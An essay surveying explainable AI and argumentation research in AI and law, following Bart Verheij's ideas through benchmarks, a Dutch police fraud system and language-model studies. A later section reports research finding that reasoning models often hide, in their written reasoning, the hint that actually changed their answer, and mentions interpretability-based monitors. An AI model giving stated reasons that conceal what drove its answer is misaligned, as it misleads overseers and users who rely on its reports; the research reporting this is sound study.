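In *Responsible AI*, a talk at Imperial College London, Steging (2022) distinguished whether an AI system can explain its behaviour from whether it behaves responsibly. Most research on explainable AI is about the first question.

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, are applied after a system has made its decision. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula that approximates the system near that case. SHAP takes the difference between this output and the average output and uses a method from game theory to divide it among the input features. Both provide evidence of what influenced the output, and both can be used without knowing the correct rule. A defended reason does not provide such evidence by itself, but it can show that a feature ought to count, which LIME and SHAP cannot do. Steging, Renooij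 and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, tried both methods and found that a network may rely on the relevant features and still have an unsound rationale. For example, a network that puts the pension age at 45 correctly relies on age but applies the wrong threshold.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to any after-the-fact explanation of a complicated system. A simple explanation that matched the system on every input could replace it, and one that does not match on every input is sometimes wrong. For high-stakes decisions Rudin therefore wants models that people can understand from the start, and she argues that these are often about as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Such a model lets people inspect the rule before it is applied to anyone, which is a stronger guarantee than a reason given case by case. But a model can be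 easy to understand and still have no justification, like Verheij's one-button machine. A critical discussion also lets people raise objections that the model's designers never thought of.

Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences reports that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and expect a few relevant causes, fitted to what they already know. Steging and colleagues point out that researchers in AI and law had long built systems with such features, including programs that cite counterexamples and models of dialogue in court. Miller's account helps in choosing what to tell a particular person, whereas a full list of reasons for and against does not. However, an explanation can satisfy the listener and still be wrong. In a critical discussion, the listener may also turn out to be right, and then the answer should change. It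 is not well known whether lawyers would want a tailored explanation or a critical discussion. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studied legal experts because little was known about what they expect from explanations of AI.

Argumentation-based explanation comes closest to Verheij's own proposal. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2024), in *Arguments based on domain rules in prediction justifications*, observe that methods for explaining predictions after the fact often cannot refer to the rules of a field. Their method justifies a prediction with arguments about whether such rules apply. A lawyer can dispute such an argument, for instance by pointing to an exception, but would find it hard to dispute a list of influential features in this way.

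### Reasons that did not produce the decision

A persuasive argument may have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. Good reasons can be easy to find, as an example in Verheij's address shows. In 2014 IBM demonstrated a program that found reasons for and against banning the sale of violent video games to minors. Verheij pointed out that people had already typed lists of such reasons into public websites. A program that can find respectable arguments for either side can also find them for a decision it made on other grounds.

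The best reply starts with courts, which have the same problem with people. Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable AI and Law* that the expertise behind legal decisions may be opaque even to the people who make them. An appeal court examines whether the written reasons support the judgment, not what went through the judge's mind, and a decision that no good reason supports should fail. This reply is fair for a single case but poor for a system that decides thousands, because a hidden bias could affect many decisions, each with a different acceptable reason.

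One can treat a system's reason as a prediction of what it will do in other cases. If it rejects a claim because the act was not imputable, then changing only that fact should change the outcome. Test sets can check this over many cases. People can then establish whether a reason is good by discussing it, and whether the system follows it by testing. Verheij's group had developed both the discussion and the testing, but the 2021 experiments include only the testing.

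### A working system at the Dutch police

Another solution is to let the arguments themselves produce the decision. Floris Bex described such a system in his 2023 presidential address to the same association, published as *AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024). The Dutch police receive about 60,000 reports of alleged online trade fraud a year, some of which do not concern a crime. The system contains the relevant law and police policy as arguments. In simplified form, there is fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product, and the seller used deception, such as a false location. A delivery failure undercuts the argument that the seller sent nothing. The system extracts facts from the complainant's story and requests only missing facts that could still change the conclusion.

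The system's advice on whether to file a report agrees with that of police staff about 90% of the time. Its explanation is faithful because it comes from the same rules as the advice. The developers tried machine learning for extracting the facts but ended up relying mainly on hand-written text patterns. So this hybrid, one of the best working examples of what Verheij wants, is largely a knowledge system.

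Bex and Verheij agree that knowledge and data belong together, but Bex puts more emphasis on testing systems with real users. In an experiment with more than 1,700 people, participants received the system's advice not to file a report because their case was probably not criminal fraud. Of those given no explanation, 40 to 60% filed a report anyway, compared with 20 to 35% of those given an explanation. Bex concludes that explanations increase citizens' trust. Greater trust is welcome when the advice is right, but the experiment does not show that explanations helped anyone notice wrong advice.

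Police dispatchers reacted differently to a system that predicts the route of fleeing suspects. They followed its predictions only when these matched their own intuitions, and explanations hardly influenced them. Verheij derives what AI should be like from how law works, but how law works doesn't tell us how much a given group of people will care about reasons. Both studies also tested explanations that people could only accept or ignore. In a critical discussion, a dispatcher could object that a road was closed, and the system would have to defend its prediction or change it.

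## Language models and hybrid argumentation (2023 to 2026)

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, giving the public a data system that could take part in a discussion. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce the likely next word. It would give reasons for almost any position and respond to objections. Verheij was not satisfied, although this looks like much of what he had asked for in 2017.

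In September 2023, Verheij objected that ChatGPT sometimes produced a very exact argument and sometimes could not reason logically at all, as Vlek (2023) reported in *Responsible AI should be capable of logical reasoning*. Nobody understood when or why this happened, so he concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable. It also invented facts. When asked about the Groningen geneticist Jantina Tammes, its answer was well written but gave the wrong places of birth and death.

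He went further in June 2024, in a Dutch interview with De Actuaris (2024), a journal for actuaries. He said that machine learning cannot reason correctly and that it is not feasible to make it keep to ethical limits. He saw no chance of data-driven AI being a serious partner in an ethical conversation. He argued that only people can set the limits, because only people can deliberate about them. Some of his claims were about the present: he said that the means of training AI ethically did not exist "now", and that the guarantee logic gives was out of reach "now". Later systems can therefore prove him wrong about reasoning and training. Test scores cannot settle who should set the limits, because that is partly a question of authority.

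### Witness puzzles

His group then measured the unevenness. In May 2025 Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, turned attack graphs into puzzles about witnesses. Fixed test questions can end up in a model's training data, so their program generates new puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, and can make them as large as it likes. Every puzzle has the same rule: "Witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying." Here is one of them, slightly shortened:

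- Alice says the train is late.
- Bob says Alice is lying.
- Charlie says Alice is lying.
- Dan says Charlie is lying.

One should not believe that the train is late. Nobody disputes Dan, so his testimony stands and Charlie's falls, which removes one attack on Alice. But nobody disputes Bob either, so his attack on Alice stands. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that one should believe the train is late. It followed the chain from Dan to Alice but left Bob out of its final step. It answered correctly when the researchers put the four statements in reverse order.

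In a linear graph, each new witness accuses the previous one, and one should believe the first witness if the number of witnesses is odd. In a branching graph, several such chains lead to the first witness, and one should believe her only if every chain has an even length. "Yes" is therefore the right answer in only 8.85% of the branching puzzles, so a program that always answers "no" scores 91%, much like Verheij's machine that always answers "guilty".

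The researchers therefore also report the Matthews correlation, which takes all four kinds of right and wrong answer into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong "yes" answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of right and wrong "no" answers. On the paper's scale for the Matthews correlation, 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in per cent, then the Matthews correlation.

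| Model | Linear | Branching | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 48.0 / 0 | 91.1 / 0 | 91.1 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4 / 8.4 | 74.6 / 21.1 | 83.4 / 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 / 47.5 | 51.8 / 24.2 | 75.4 / 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6 / 29.7 | 46.5 / 13.6 | 75.8 / 19.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 / 20.9 | 58.5 / 17.1 | 79.1 / 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8 / 19.5 | 33.6 / 9.9 | 61.8 / 7.0 |
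| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 / 56.6 | 86.8 / 48.7 | 89.7 / 32.3 |

None of these models is as accurate on the branching puzzles as always answering "no" would be, though all do better than chance. Shuffling the statements raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy but lowered its correlation, because it said "yes" less often and missed more of the puzzles where "yes" was right.

The paper also reports recall, the share of "yes" puzzles that a model gets right, and precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The two columns seem to be swapped for the unshuffled puzzles, since only the reverse reading fits the accuracy figures. With the columns switched back, GPT-4o answered "yes" to about 1,425 of the branching puzzles, and 213 of those answers were right. The paper states that shuffling raised GPT-4o's recall and lowered its precision, but on the corrected figures recall fell from 95%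 to 76% and precision rose from 15% to 23%. The paper's explanation, that GPT-4o tends to accept the first statement it is given, fits the corrected figures better than the printed ones.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built for reasoning, solved all 75 linear puzzles the researchers gave it. They didn't give it more because it was expensive to run. They also gave it 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and it solved 91.6%. Its 22 mistakes were all "yes" answers. On the linear puzzles it sometimes noticed the odd-even pattern and used that to justify its answer. Counting is a valid way to solve these puzzles, but the researchers had in mind the weighing of testimony, and they say they did not investigate how the models reached their answers.

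The wording is also less precise than the graphs. Read literally, the rule is to disbelieve a witness as soon as anybody accuses her, even if the accuser is no longer believed. A model that read it this way would answer "no" to every puzzle with two or more witnesses. GPT-4o mostly erred in the other direction, so the wording does not explain most of its errors, but it could lower a more careful model's score.

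### Newer models and harder tests

All seven models are now out of date, and the authors expected that newer ones might solve the puzzles. The closest recent test is *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,440 problems in a formalism where one builds arguments from premises and rules, and preferences help to determine which attacks succeed. Depending on the task, the model must work out which claims stand or add something that changes the outcome, and a program checks its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5% completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 62.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 88.1% on the five simplest levels to 76.5% on the five most complex. These problems are harder than chains of witnesses, so a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably solve most of the 2025 puzzles. *ArgGYM* did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary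 models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 57.5%, when it had to identify where the support for a rejected claim fails and which attackers are responsible. A person in a critical discussion would most want to know this sort of thing. However, its answers were usually close, and they scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit.

Deveci and colleagues also used their checker to train a small model, rewarding it for correct answers. The model's success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that require changing the outcome, such as attacking or defending a claim, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on analysis tasks. On a separate test in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, before or after training. Training thus improved the model's ability to argue much more than its ability to judge arguments,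 and Verheij's proposal requires both.

Language models do less well on tests in ordinary language, though these tests mostly cover older models. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 tasks from 33 data sets, including spotting fallacies and writing counterarguments. On tasks such as telling which side an argument is on, models that saw a few examples averaged 0.486 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only closed model tested was GPT-4.1, from 2025. In law, *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports that 19 models, including reasoning models, correctly labelled less than 70% of items in constitutional reasoning, and that logically irrelevant features strongly influenced them. The complaint of 2023 still holds, at least for those models.

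### Proofs and checkers

The clearest evidence against the claim that machine learning cannot reason correctly comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from a matrix. Unlike the better-known determinant, the permanent cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Lean checks proofs but does not produce them, so the models did the reasoning, and it was correct.

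Verheij was more accurate about the guarantee of logic, which still comes from the checker, a knowledge system in his sense. Some of the best machine reasoning of 2026 thus combines the two kinds of system, as he had advised since 2017. But his subject is defeasible reasoning, whereas a proof that Lean accepts stays valid whatever one learns later. Lean also cannot establish that a sign on a tower is speech.

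Checkers for defeasible reasoning exist too. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a language model translates a problem into answer set programming, a logic language that can express defaults with exceptions. A solver runs the result and reports errors, which the model then corrects. This raised scores by 52% on average relative to language models alone, and it did much better than classical logic on tasks with defaults and exceptions. Such a system eases an old problem of knowledge systems, that somebody has to write down all the knowledge they use. But the solver only ensures that the conclusion follows from the rules, so the conclusion can still be wrong if the model mistranslates a statute.

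### Ethical training

Some of the methods of ethical training that Verheij said were missing in 2024 now exist. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Steging's networks in 2021 similarly did well on ordinary cases without having learned the whole rule.

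Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), also from Anthropic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the preceding account, which shows that training can carry over to new situations, but anyone who relies on such a system needs it to carry over nearly always. Ethical training is therefore undependable, though Verheij was wrong to call it hopeless.

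A partner in an ethical conversation also has to apply a principle and lay out the steps. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models on this. They scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the problem lay in the output format and the task framing, so "no chance" looks too strong here as well.

As language models get better at deliberating about ethical limits, Verheij's reason for leaving those limits to people gets weaker, because it assumes that only people can deliberate about them. Accountability is a stronger reason. For example, Anthropic has to answer for Claude's constitution, however well Claude can discuss it.

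### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) write that models give explanations that do not match the process they followed. One of their two references, the 2021 study by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, cannot support this claim because its small networks gave no explanations.

Experiments that change one thing and observe the effect on the answer provide better evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader could have disputed every stated reason without addressing the hint that changed the answer.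 Both models are old by now, so these rates may no longer hold.

One could also look inside the model. According to Lindsey's update, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Better tools could reveal that a model's stated reason was not the real one, but for now they serve the company's engineers, not the person arguing with the model.

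### Hybrid argumentation

Verheij responds to these weaknesses by making people part of the system. He and four colleagues organised a workshop from 31 March to 4 April 2025, and the Lorentz Center's *Hybrid Argumentation and Responsible AI* (2025) gives their definition of a hybrid argumentation system. In such a system, humans and AI systems interact through language, give good reasons for and against the positions they suggest, and thereby improve each other's argumentation. The result should be opinions that are true or worthy of acceptance, or decisions that are good or well considered.

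Unlike his 2019 proposal, this definition does not mention explicit knowledge, and an ordinary chatbot comes close to meeting its first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet because the improvement must be mutual.

The paper by Musi and colleagues came out of the workshop. Its authors include Steging and two of the organisers, but not Verheij. In the paper's example, a child asks ChatGPT how to persuade her parents to buy her a new smartphone, and it lists tactics without asking her age or why she wants the phone. The paper proposes "reasonable parrots" instead, four characters played by a language model. One asks for the user's reasons, one rebuts them, one offers alternatives and one points out fallacies. If the child says that all her friends have new phones, a parrot might reply that her parents will probably see this as following a trend.

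The user may end the conversation at any time. This is one answer to Verheij's open question of who ends the discussion, but it suits a child with a phone better than a court, where somebody has to decide. The paper reports trying the instructions on three models, but it includes no test of whether anyone reasoned better as a result. The parrots are meant to improve the user's reasoning regardless of how well they perform themselves, which covers only one direction of hybrid argumentation. For the other direction, the paper cites work showing that models have trouble recognising a valid counterargument without also changing their basic position.

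Verheij has since returned to reasoning with evidence. In September 2025 he gave a keynote on arguments, scenarios and probabilities, *Hybrid Reasoning with Evidence* (Verheij, 2025), and that December he co-organised a workshop in Turin, which van Leeuwen, Scheffers and Verheij summarise in *AI for Evidential Reasoning*. He has been on the executive board of the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence project since 2026, according to the University of Groningen. On his own page, he presents his programme as questions, such as whether machines can contribute to a reasonable discussion. These questions are more open than what he told the actuaries about ethical conversation.

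### Computing the answer from the arguments

Some researchers calculate a language model's answer from its reasons, much as the Dutch police system does with its rules. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compare ways of doing this. In an existing method called ArgLLM, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates the strength of each between 0 and 1. A formula then combines them. Suppose that the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one attacking argument of strength 0.4. The formula first gives

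(1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

Because this result is positive, the claim moves 0.4 of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.7. The system accepts any claim that ends at 0.5 or higher. If a user shows that the attacking argument deserves 0.9, the first step gives −0.1 and the claim drops to 0.45. The system then rejects the claim, and everyone can follow how the objection changed the answer.

However, this reduced accuracy. Han and colleagues used six collections of debates and discussions to test how well systems predicted the outcome, such as which side won. ArgLLM was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74.4% for asking a language model directly. The researchers' own method, which builds the arguments from what each speaker said, reached 78.4%. It starts the claim at a probability supplied by a separate decision model, and accuracy fell when the claim started at 0.5 instead. The decision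 model alone scored 77.0%, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. Much of the answer therefore comes from a number for which the system gives no reasons. The test is also an odd one for Verheij's purposes, since the side that wins over an audience may not have the better arguments.

To check facts, Han and colleagues let the more credible of two conflicting pieces of evidence attack the other and use grounded semantics to find which pieces survive. A language model then gives the verdict, which can depart from the argument graph. In all six comparisons, the model did better when given only the surviving evidence than a model given all the evidence, and it reached 87.5% on one collection. *ART* (2026) uses no formal semantics and has a language model judge a tournament between supporting and attacking arguments. Users of such systems can read the arguments but cannot check that the answer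 follows from them.

### The projection for 2025

The diagram in Verheij's 2017 lecture showed argumentation systems arriving in 2025. By that year, anyone could ask a chatbot for reasons for and against an answer, request alternatives and raise objections. The kind of conversation he had described was possible on time, but mainly because of larger data systems rather than the combination of data and knowledge systems. Researchers who did combine the two mostly did not use his mathematics. Han and colleagues use Dung's grounded semantics and formulas for strength, and *ArgGYM* also relies mainly on grounded semantics. Even the benchmark from Verheij's own group uses attack graphs instead of case models.

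If an argumentation system must also give the reasons that determine its answer, and change the answer when those reasons fail, 2025 was too early a date for such systems. The police system for online fraud comes close, but only in one narrow field. In September 2026, the organisers of *Designing Hybrid Argumentation Systems*, a University of Groningen workshop with Bex as keynote speaker, were still asking how to develop tools in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.
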